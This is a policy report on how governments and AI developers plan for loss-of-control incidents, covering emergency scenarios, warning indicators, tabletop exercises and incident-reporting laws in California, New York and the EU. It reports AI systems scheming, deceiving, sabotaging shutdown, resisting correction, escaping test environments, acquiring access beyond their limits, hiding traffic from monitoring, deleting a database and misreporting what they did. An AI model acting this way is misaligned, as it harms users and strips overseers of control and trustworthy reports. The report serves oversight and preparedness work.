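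## Researchers' plans for loss of control, 2024 to 2026

No government plan described so far includes steps for loss of control, the most extreme kind of AI incident. Researchers at think tanks and universities have tried to fill the gap. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, points out that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank in Washington, describes the AI Action Plan as a "high-level blueprint" that leaves open questions about who has the authority to act.

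AI safety researchers had neglected the subject too. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, says they concentrated on prevention and did little work on managing an incident because many people assumed it was impossible. Meanwhile, the term "loss of control" appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and in a bill before the US Senate, although policymakers had no "actionable, shared understanding" of what it means, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025).

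### Three emergencies for the US government

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. For each threat, the researchers described a plausible scenario, listed ways officials might detect, prevent or respond to it, and looked for gaps. They didn't estimate how likely the scenarios were, but they called their detailed AI takeover scenario "quite unlikely".

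In the loss-of-control story, an AI company uses a new model to automate its research, which speeds the work up about tenfold. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear that a less careful rival will build a similar model first. Earlier versions of the model designed most of the security measures around it, and the staff can't reliably check whether those measures work. Some employees worry about national security but don't know which official to call.

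The other two stories involve a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it. In one, a foreign state steals the weights from a company that had paused development to improve its safeguards. In the other, a company publishes the weights after its own safety tests, and within a few months somebody finds a cheap way to bypass the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons.

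Wasil and colleagues say that within 48 hours of detecting the danger in the loss-of-control scenario, the government should halt the model's development, secure the weights, and bring together AI and national security experts. Later steps would be up to the president, and the researchers speculate that the United States would nationalise AI development and explore a treaty with China. To halt a private company's research within two days, officials would need a legal power they could use immediately, and the researchers don't identify one in their list of first steps.

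In all three scenarios, the best time to act is before the emergency. Nobody can recall model weights once they have spread, and a model whose abilities are growing quickly is easier to stop early. Much of the advice therefore covers how to learn of the danger sooner.

| Stage | Weakness in 2024 | Main remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A developer's staff may see the danger first, and the government may hear late or not at all | Regular interviews with staff; government auditors inside companies; a hotline with trained staff |
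| Escalation | A junior official may not know whom to tell, and a senior one may not see why the news matters | An AI emergency preparedness office; briefings and training; written triggers for activating a plan |
| Response | Officials have thought little about what to do, and theft of the weights would leave them few options | Plans for specific scenarios; drills; clear duties for each agency; better protection of weights; communication channels with other countries |

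Detection was weak partly because of gaps in the law. President Biden's executive order required developers to report safety test results, but not a dangerous ability that a researcher happened to notice during development. The order's revocation ended even that requirement.

### Recognising that control is slipping

A year after that study, RAND published a report on loss of control alone, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This fairly broad definition could cover a system that its developer could still switch off if somebody noticed in time.

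Researchers argue that loss of control is becoming more plausible because studies of advanced models have found warning signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (an AI system copying itself without human help). A model with these abilities might evade oversight. But because the evidence concerns what models can do, planners can't use it to estimate how often a model would do these things outside a test.

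Somani and colleagues found that governments and developers had no common way of analysing the risk. They had not agreed on which abilities could lead to loss of control, how safeguards would affect those abilities, or which warning signs were best to watch. Detection depended on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring, and outside evaluators checked little of either. A model may also behave differently during tests. Detection is even harder for open-source models, because people can change them and run them without monitoring.

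Companies' safety frameworks also had no consistent approach to escalation, the step from noticing a problem to treating it as an emergency, and there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Suppose the maker of the imaginary freight-booking agent discovers one evening that the agent has started a copy of itself on a port's computer, and the engineers expect to remove it by morning. Without an agreed threshold, they could reasonably wait to declare an emergency, and by morning there might be copies in five ports.

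To improve detection, Somani and colleagues want governments, developers and others to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it. Developers and researchers would work on more reliable standard tests. Governments would encourage people to share information and help track large computing resources. To improve escalation, developers would write protocols and rehearse them regularly, while governments would consider making companies report risks and incidents. Governments would also give developers' employees a protected way to raise the alarm.

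In the freight case, these measures might lead someone to call a ministry that same evening. The official who answered would still need to know whether one copy on one computer was enough to activate a plan.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, tried to answer that kind of question with a method from Cold War intelligence. Analysts decided in advance which events might precede an attack, such as a build-up of military equipment, and then watched for them. These events are called *indicators*, and evidence that one of them is happening is called an *indication*. The three researchers work at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, and drew on four closed discussions with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts.

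They propose seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own while appearing to follow its operator's.
- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable users or works on its operators to gain access.
- **Deception:** it creates false beliefs by misstating or leaving out important facts.
- **Self-preservation:** it tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains tools, permissions or human help beyond its limits.
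- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it learned the wrong goal in training, and the mistake shows only in new situations.
- **Drift:** its behaviour gradually gets worse over months of use.

The researchers report signs of all seven. In one 2025 case, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the data could not be restored. In a laboratory test by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made such sabotage less common but didn't eliminate it for every model.

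Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale of warning levels, modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
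| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control has fundamentally failed, corrections don't work and the harm is large |

The scale would be hard to use, because two careful officials could give the same event different ratings. The deleted database was an isolated incident in real use, which suggests level 2. But the researchers see deception, self-preservation and scheming in the assistant's behaviour, and three indicators in one case, with concealment and measurable harm, are signs of level 4.

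The researchers take no position on which level applied in February 2026, and they say that "hard evidence" of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. They warn that the systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that at the highest levels AI may act too fast for people to contain it. The scale would be most useful if loss of control developed slowly, as they expect. Officials could then use it to judge when to prepare, although the researchers left the measures for each level to later work.

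### Deciding what to shut down

Once officials believe that an AI system is out of control, they have to decide how much disruption to accept to stop it. Somani and colleagues regard firewalls and other ordinary cyber defences as essential but say they may not be enough. Containment may also fail if the system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. They advise developers to prepare quick, flexible measures and to work with others on better ones, while governments strengthen the security of model weights and encourage safer practices. This makes the developer the main responder, which is sensible while the system runs on the developer's own machines, but a government would need its own options once the system has spread.

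Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, deals mainly with that later stage. He takes his definition from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A government needs a response plan for cases where it would be extremely costly. Where it would be impossible, only work done beforehand to make sure that people keep some way of regaining control can help. For example, power stations could keep a physical shutdown that only people can operate.

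He also separates accidental loss of control, in which, for example, many AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. Accidents suit "circuit breakers", automatic cut-offs like those that halt a stock market during a crash. Engineers can design these for a quick restart, on the assumption that the trouble will end when the systems stop interacting. Against an adversarial system, officials would take increasingly severe steps, each needing approval at a higher level, and keep every step in force until they had verified that the danger was over.

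Gruetzemacher sorts these measures into three classes. Class 0 disrupts no more than a single data centre. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, such as groups of data centres or parts of a communications network. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure, including electricity, on a wide scale and could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He would reserve Class 2 for cases where humanity was about to lose control of its future, and would require very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level. He admits that such evidence may not arrive quickly.

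His rule for moving up a class is that the incident should threaten roughly as much damage as the containment would cause. If disconnecting a country's main data centres for a day would cost £5 billion, officials should not do it over an incident expected to cause £50 million in losses, but they could if expected losses approached £5 billion. This comes closer to an activation threshold than most AI plans do. But officials would have to forecast the damage, and a system that was spreading quietly might have caused almost no losses on the day when stopping it would be cheapest.

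The response also has to continue after containment. If officials reconnect the data centres while the system survives somewhere, they may have to contain it again. Somebody therefore has to decide when it is safe to reconnect, under growing pressure from businesses and hospitals that need the service. Gruetzemacher notes that leaving some infrastructure disconnected, or replacing it, would give the most certainty, but he doubts that governments would do so after anything short of a near-existential disaster.

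Gruetzemacher therefore emphasizes resilience. A country with food reserves, spare medicines and backup power could survive a shutdown more easily, so its leaders would be more willing to order one. He adds that strong resilience might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, but this is much more speculative because it assumes the system would weigh its chances roughly as a hostile state would.

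His framework leaves out detection and verification, and he lists the lack of guidance on telling an accident from an adversary's actions as a limitation. A circuit breaker that resets quickly suits an accident but could be a serious mistake against an adversary. In the first hours, officials may see only that systems in several countries are behaving abnormally.

### Officials rehearse a loss of control

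RAND ran an exercise on this kind of uncertainty four times in 2025, starting in the spring. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents whose motives are unknown. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

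In the first half, the participants' advice depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. Those who suspected China saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting by itself, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess could have ruled out the right response.

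The participants found some "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to shut down selected systems, but didn't know which ones were most at risk or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with the companies that ran them.

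In the second half, participants in all four sessions also wanted a back channel to China, set up beforehand, for discussing a rogue AI agent. In one session, participants realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they were relying on to organise the response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines. Some thought the threat might justify it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

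Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted a detailed plan written before the crisis and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to produce one.

These results are more useful as a list of questions that a plan should answer than as evidence of how a real government would behave. Current or former US officials filled only 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions, and 11 of those were in the last session. Most of the other participants were analysts from RAND and similar organisations. The scenario also revealed after a week that AI agents were responsible, whereas officials in a real crisis might have to keep acting on suspicion.

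The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an earlier simulation, held at a Washington symposium in April 2025. Participants played US agencies and foreign governments that had received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Signs of foreign interference followed, then hints that China might have developed an AI system with human-level general ability. Peter Huang, a participant, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and that writing one to cover every threat seemed impossible.

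In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on exercises they ran with 15 to 20 senior policymakers in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks, so no AI system escaped control. The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because they had no agreed threshold for one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. Both problems would be worse in a loss of control, when the developer might not understand what its model was doing.

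### Whether loss of control needs its own plan

One side of the dispute would rely on existing all-hazards plans. The RAND exercise gives this view some support, because much of what the participants asked for, such as secure communications and backups for finance, food and health care, would help in almost any disaster. Planners also have everyday AI failures to deal with. RAND lists agents that wiped companies' code and systems that falsely accused people, and cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. General preparations might help with these failures too, while a plan for loss of control might go unused for decades.

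This is a good argument about looking after people, but it leaves out that the government would cause some of the harm by turning off the networks or the electricity, as it does in Gruetzemacher's more severe classes. An all-hazards plan can cover how to keep a hospital running without power, but it is unlikely to include rules on who may cut the power to stop an AI system, what evidence that person needs, or how long the cut may last.

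Another objection is that loss of control is too poorly defined to plan for sensibly, and definitions do vary widely. The US Senate bill, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, includes an AI system that behaves contrary to human instruction, which could, read broadly, cover the coding assistant that deleted a database. Gruetzemacher counts only catastrophes. A plan might be activated too often under the Senate bill's definition and too late under Gruetzemacher's.

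The objection is therefore right about activation thresholds, which no one has yet written well, but less convincing about the rest of a plan. Officials don't need to settle the definition to find out whom to call at each developer, check which laws let them order a shutdown, or take the no-regret steps. Huang's doubt about a plan that covers everything doesn't count against this more limited work either.

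In October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, which they expected within six to twelve months. Lawson (2026) responds sceptically in *The Day After 2*, arguing that cyber policy has followed the same pattern for thirty years, in which experts treat disaster as inevitable and assume that the public will panic, and journalists then treat the experts' scenario as evidence of the threat. This is a fair warning about exercises such as RAND's, which assumed a loss of control and so can't show that one is likely. But a government can reasonably spend a few weeks deciding who would be in charge, even if it thinks the event unlikely.

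Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) rejects the idea that AI agents "go rogue", though it acknowledges that well-known agents had been "on a hacking spree" that year. The choice of words matters for deciding who is to blame, but a port with an agent in its computers has to remove it either way.

Supporters of a separate plan argue that a loss of control has no outside attacker to deter, so threats of arrest, sanctions or retaliation would have no obvious target. This alone is a weak argument for a separate plan, because governments already have plans for floods and epidemics, which can't be deterred either. Unlike those, an adversarial AI system might change its behaviour in response to what the authorities do. Plans for cyberattacks allow for an opponent that adapts, but they also expect investigators to find the people behind the attack. In a loss of control, the team that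 normally looks for a culprit would need another job, probably working with the developer to find out where the system is running and what it is trying to do.

The system might also spread across borders. Gruetzemacher says that no country could manage a widely distributed system without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. This gives governments a strong reason to make agreements in advance, but a weaker reason to each write a separate domestic plan. A US plan could name the official who calls Beijing, as RAND's participants wanted, but it could not make China switch off a data centre.

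The last argument is that the AI system could disable the tools that responders need. *Race Against the AI*, an essay from Harvard's Davis Center, describes a simulation called Red Horizon in which US commanders are watching their forces on a large screen when the monitoring system crashes for no known reason. They later face a nuclear-armed AI. A conventional cyberattack or a long power cut could also leave commanders without information, so every emergency plan should include a way to work without the usual networks. Loss of control adds another problem if responders use the same AI model that they have to shut down. The shutdown would also disable their analysts' software, so they would need to have practised working without it.

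Together, these arguments favour adding to existing plans over writing a separate one. Chatham House similarly suggests that international bodies update the frameworks they already have to cover AI crises, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes measures to fit China's existing emergency system. Either an addition or a separate plan could satisfy the criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which are whether a country has an emergency plan or procedure that covers AI, has arrangements between agencies, and has held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024.

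US guidance of October 2026 on control incidents covers less extreme cases. An addition for loss of control would have to name an official who can order a developer or data centre to stop, and a deputy in case that official can't be reached. It would also have to specify how much evidence each level of disruption requires, how to warn hospitals and other essential users, and who can authorise a restart. Governments could settle most of this without predicting how an AI system might escape, but they would have to decide how much damage they were willing to cause when they only suspected a loss of control.

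## What frontier developers must tell governments, and how

A government may learn of an AI incident only from the developer, so its contingency plan depends on the step in the developer's own incident plan for notifying the authorities. The developer's engineers need to know which events to report, whom to contact and how quickly. Until recently, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly decided these things themselves. California and the European Union now decide some of them, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027.

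### What companies promised before the state laws

By November 2025, only two of five large American developers had promised in their published safety frameworks to tell a government about a dangerous model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Anthropic would notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the second of its safety levels. Google DeepMind would "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Neither company named an agency or set a deadline. The institute found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI, and recorded no standing government contact at any of the five.

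Both promises depend on what a model can do, so an incident alone does not trigger them. If a fairly weak model broke into another company's computers, Anthropic's promise would not apply. Google DeepMind's applies only if the company judges that its safeguards have left a serious risk, so if it trusted its safeguards, it would not have to share anything.

OpenAI told the institute that it could restrict what a model could do and could return to an earlier version worldwide, as it had done after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. It also had formal incident plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call, but the institute found no commitment in them to call a government. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported having a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, a threshold for declaring an emergency, and a 24-hour protocol with contacts at the relevant government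 agencies. This is the company's own account, and a contact list can go out of date, but the American companies had published nothing similar.

The institute did not assess Microsoft. In July 2025, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral committed to signing the EU's code of practice, while Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*. The companies that signed therefore accepted the code's reporting deadlines, regardless of the commitments in their own frameworks.

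Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish these frameworks, explain in them how they identify and respond to the most serious incidents, and comply with them. A developer that promised in its framework to call a named agency within a day would now be legally bound to do so. That makes the promise more valuable, but it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

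### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's emergency management agency, within 15 days of discovering it. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

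- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

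A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

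So most reportable incidents involve harm that has already happened. Only the clause on deception clearly covers a near miss. This also weakens the law's emergency provision, which gives a developer 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The provision applies only to what already counts as a critical safety incident. A model that had entered a hospital's computers and was about to switch off the ventilators might not count until a patient was hurt.

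LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out a related gap: companies have no duty to tell Cal OES about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must however send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. A dangerous model could therefore appear in a summary before it caused an incident, but the summaries are too infrequent to be of much use in an emergency.

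Developers and the public can report incidents through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law requires the reporting system to include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. CISA's voluntary checklist asks for far more, such as the model's version and the outside systems it could reach.

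The law requires Cal OES to review every developer report but sets no deadline and prescribes no further step. The office may forward a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and legislators may receive redacted copies, according to CalMatters (2025). The office's first annual summary, with anonymized and combined information, is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

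### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two states now define a critical safety incident in almost identical words, so New York's law has the same gap as California's for dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone, including the weakness in the 24-hour rule.

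New York and California differ mainly in how quickly developers must report incidents. New York allows 72 hours and California allows 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its decision on whether an event counts as an incident.

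Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office must review each report from a developer and consider telling the attorney general, and it may tell other public bodies. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York also requires each large developer to file the names and details of a first, second and third contact, and to renew the filing at least every two years. These contacts must receive inquiries from the office and other government bodies about matters under the act. This is the closest either state law comes to a standing contact between governments and developers. A state official who heard about an incident from a victim would know whom to call, although the act doesn't require any of the three to be reachable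 at night.

Both states may accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least as strict. Under New York's law, a developer that reports to the federal government must send the state office a copy at the same time. California's law has no such requirement, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports directly and have to rely on federal officials to pass them on.

The federal government has so far put more effort into opposing state AI laws than into writing such a standard. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself; that takes a court or Congress. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and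 colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, reports that California was proposing to strengthen its law in November 2026 and that Illinois has adopted a similar framework. A successful challenge would still do serious damage, because the remaining federal rule on incident reporting, described below, was not written for AI developers.

### The European Union's deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce it.

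A company can use the code of practice to show that it complies. The code's chapter on safety, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), turns "undue delay" into numbers of days:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights
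- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

A company has longer to report a death than a power cut, perhaps because the aim is to hear first about harm that could spread. Meta refused to sign the code of practice, so it is not bound by these deadlines. It is still subject to the act, and would have to show some other way that it had reported without undue delay.

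The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model helped cause the incident. A port could be at a standstill for a week before the developer connected its model with the disruption, and the developer would then have two days to report it. To detect incidents sooner, signatories agree to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users how to report problems.

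The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, what the company has done and anything it recommends that the authorities do. Including recommendations is unusual and potentially the most useful part in an emergency, because the developer may be the only one who knows that a certain password needs changing or that a certain server has to go offline. The company can mark information it doesn't yet have as missing. It then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

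The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A company need not report a near miss by itself, but its report on a serious incident should include any patterns of near misses that might help explain it.

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. A company could have both duties if it made a general-purpose model and also sold, say, a medical product built on it. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* advises such companies to align their two reporting procedures where they can.

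### The pending US rule for critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 will require infrastructure operators that are victims of cyber incidents to report them to CISA within 72 hours, and to report ransom payments within 24 hours. These requirements won't apply until CISA issues a final rule. The agency missed the legal deadline in October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). It also missed the next target, September 2026.

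The 2024 draft would cover larger organisations in sixteen sectors, plus some others, such as hospitals and communications providers, whatever their size. One security executive told Poireault that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. CISA could subpoena those that didn't. Organisations that reported an incident would have to keep logs and other evidence for two years afterwards. In return, the public could not obtain their reports and regulators could not use them in enforcement, though neither protection would cover the incident itself.

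CIRCIA would help most when an AI agent is inside an operator's network and the agent's developer doesn't know. The operator could report unexplained activity without having to work out that AI was involved. But it can report only what it has noticed, and an agent with a valid password may look much like an employee.

### A Monday in January 2027

Suppose a large San Francisco developer sells its models in New York and Europe and has signed the EU code. Over the weekend it tests how well a new model can find security flaws. At 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, an engineer discovers that the model left the test environment and used a leaked password it found online to enter another company's systems. That company manages appointments for clinics in the United States and Germany. The model copied some staff passwords and stopped when the test ended on Sunday night. As far as anyone knows, no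 patient has been harmed.

| By | Who tells whom | Condition | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 12 January | Developer tells the police or another suitable authority (California and New York) | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing specified |
| Wednesday 13 January | Developer tells the EU's AI Office | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Nothing specified in the code |
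| Thursday 14 January | Developer tells New York's new office | A critical safety incident | Review the report; consider telling the attorney general |
| Thursday 14 January | Appointments company tells CISA | CIRCIA's rule is in force and covers the company, which learned of the breach on Monday | Notify other federal agencies, under the 2016 cyber directive |
| Saturday 16 January | Developer tells the EU's AI Office | A serious cybersecurity breach | Nothing specified in the code |
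| Tuesday 26 January | Developer tells Cal OES | A critical safety incident | Review the report |

On Monday's facts, the developer would probably not have to report to either state, because nobody is hurt and the damage is nowhere near $1 billion. In a real case in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California found that the event did not reach SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Federal guidance of October 2026 asks developers to tell the government about incidents of this kind but does not require them to.

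If the breach counts as serious and the code covers the model, the first compulsory report would be due to the EU by Saturday, even though it concerns an American model on an American company's computers.

The answer changes if the logs show that the model hid its traffic from the developer's monitoring. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably wouldn't apply, because this test measured hacking skill. The developer's lawyers would then have to decide whether the behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and careful lawyers might disagree about that. If they decided it did, the developer would have to tell New York by Thursday but would have another twelve days to tell California, where it is based.

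Suppose the model has left a program running in the appointments system, and on Tuesday the clinics lose their records. A patient misses dialysis and dies on Wednesday. A lawyer could now argue that the developer lost control of the model and that this caused a death, so the event becomes a critical safety incident. If other patients are in imminent danger, the 24-hour deadline starts too. That deadline had not started on Monday, when a warning could have saved the patient.

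Surprisingly, none of these four sets of rules requires the developer to tell the appointments company. A contract or a data protection law might, and most developers would presumably call anyway. The appointments company has the most urgent work to do. It can change the stolen passwords and search for the program on Monday morning, before any of the authorities in the table has opened a file. A sensible incident plan would have the developer call the company before reporting to any government.

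### The objection that reporting is not response

The Future Society objects that "reporting is not response", and the table's last column largely supports this. The two state offices must read the reports, but no recipient has to send anyone to respond, warn anyone outside government or order anything to stop. LawAI similarly finds it unclear what consequences SB 53's reports will have. A presentation at NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warned governments against assuming that "reporting mandates substitute for response capability".

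One defence is that the laws had another purpose. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks so that legislators can write better rules later. For that purpose, a 15-day deadline and an annual summary are reasonable. Investigators need time to find out what happened, and the NIST presentation also advised against deadlines too short for thorough analysis.

This defence works better for New York than for California. New York's legislature wrote that reporting enables the government to "monitor effectively". California's had already used nearly the same sentence, but with the words "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". California also sends its reports to an emergency management agency, which suggests that the state wanted more than statistics, but it gave the agency no new power to respond.

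The state has since moved towards the objectors' position. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI itself asked for SB 53 to be amended "to expand safeguards". In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules and revived parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would widen incident reporting, require developers to keep independently verified shutdown procedures for their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Cal OES helped develop the recommendations, which remain proposals.

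A shutdown power would be the first real answer in either state to the objection. It would make the other weaknesses of SB 53 matter more. An official with the power to stop the model in the Monday example could not use that power if the event was not reportable, or if the report arrived on 26 January. The state would need a lower reporting threshold and a much shorter deadline, which would bring more false alarms and more reports written before anyone understood the problem.

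A fairly simple way to reduce that conflict is to separate the first alert from the full report. The developer could telephone a duty officer within hours and give only the facts a responder needs: what the model entered, whether it is still active and how to stop it. The full report could follow in two weeks. The EU code already works partly this way, with an early report, updates and a later analysis of the cause, but its shortest deadline is two days. Singer and colleagues count the triage of incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. If Cal OES received more calls, it would need someone available at any hour to judge which were emergencies.

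### Channels outside the law

Developers also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Members have signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards or poison its training data; threats, meaning attempts to gain access to their models or manipulate them; and "capabilities of concern", such as advanced hacking or help with biological weapons. The forum takes no part in compulsory incident reporting, according to NIST's workshop presentation.

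In the Monday example, the developer could use the forum to explain how its model left the test environment, and other members could check their own systems that afternoon. That might prevent more harm than any of the reports in the table. But the appointments company is not a member, and governments might not hear about the incident. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how members use the agreement in practice, and found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents with other companies.

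Compulsory reporting could discourage this kind of exchange. New York's reporting period starts when a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and a message to the forum describing the event would be good evidence of what the company knew and when. A cautious lawyer might hold the message back until the company had decided whether to report. The NIST presentation recommended that governments avoid information-sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties. New York's office could address this by stating in its rules that an early warning to other developers does not by itself start the reporting period.

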